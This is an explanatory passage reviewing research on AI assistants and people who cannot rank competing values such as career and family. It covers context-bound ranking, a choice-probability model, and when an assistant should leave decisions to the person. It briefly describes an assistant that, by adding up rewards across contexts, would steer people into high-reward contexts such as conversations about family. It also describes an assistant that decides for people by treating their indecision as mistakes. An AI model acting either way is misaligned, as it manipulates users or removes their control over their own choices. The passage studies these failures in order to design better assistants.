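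Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest describing human decisions in three stages. Someone choosing between job offers might first evaluate each one separately for income, family life and sense of purpose, then weigh these values against one another as far as possible, which may leave some offers unranked, and finally decide. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone may reveal too little about the separate evaluations, and suggest that language models could help fill them in. They do not explain how a system would learn which values a person can weigh against each other.

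Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose AI assistants that rank outcomes fully within a context but not across contexts. An assistant that adds up rewards from all contexts has an incentive to move people into the contexts that yield the most reward, like the earlier assistant that turns conversations towards family. Assistants that don't rank outcomes across contexts have no such incentive, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build them at scale.

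The proposal suits an assistant whose user decides whether an evening is for work or family. If the assistant has to make that decision itself, it needs some other basis for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use standards for what a good assistant does, negotiated by the people affected, but they do not say which choice would meet those standards.

Benavoli and colleagues show that forcing people to choose can affect whether an assistant asks them. In their model, an assistant can act at once, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the assistant is certain of what the person wants, leaving the decision to them is never best.

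Now suppose the person has one utility for career and another for family, and cannot rank two options. When forced to choose, they weigh the two utilities against each other, but the weight varies from one occasion to the next. Their chance of choosing x over y is then approximately

$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\left[\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right]$$

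Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x for career and for family, t is the average weight on career, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, an option that is better by 0.15 for career and by 0.05 for family wins almost every time. An option that is better by 2 for career and worse by 1.8 for family has the same weighted advantage, 0.1, but wins only 60% of the time.

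An assistant that assumes a person has a single utility function treats this variation in their choices as mistakes. If it is also certain about that function, it will decide for them, even though their choices varied only because they could not rank the options.

Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they cannot choose between two options. The assistant would learn a separate function for each of the person's competing utilities and compare actions by their payoffs on all of these functions. In a simulated example, the method recovered two hidden functions from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that do not affect the choices. If the person makes no mistakes, no other action does better on every function than leaving the decision to them.

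This result allows the assistant to ask but does not require it to. If the person cannot rank a new job against the old one, accepting the new job at once is better on one function and worse on another, so the rule also allows that. The model also assumes that a person who is asked keeps the present arrangement unless the new one is better, which favours the old job whenever they cannot rank the two.

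The analysis with several utilities does not include a penalty for asking questions. Benavoli and colleagues include one in their single-utility version, and conclude that people who want to keep control should not penalise an assistant for asking.
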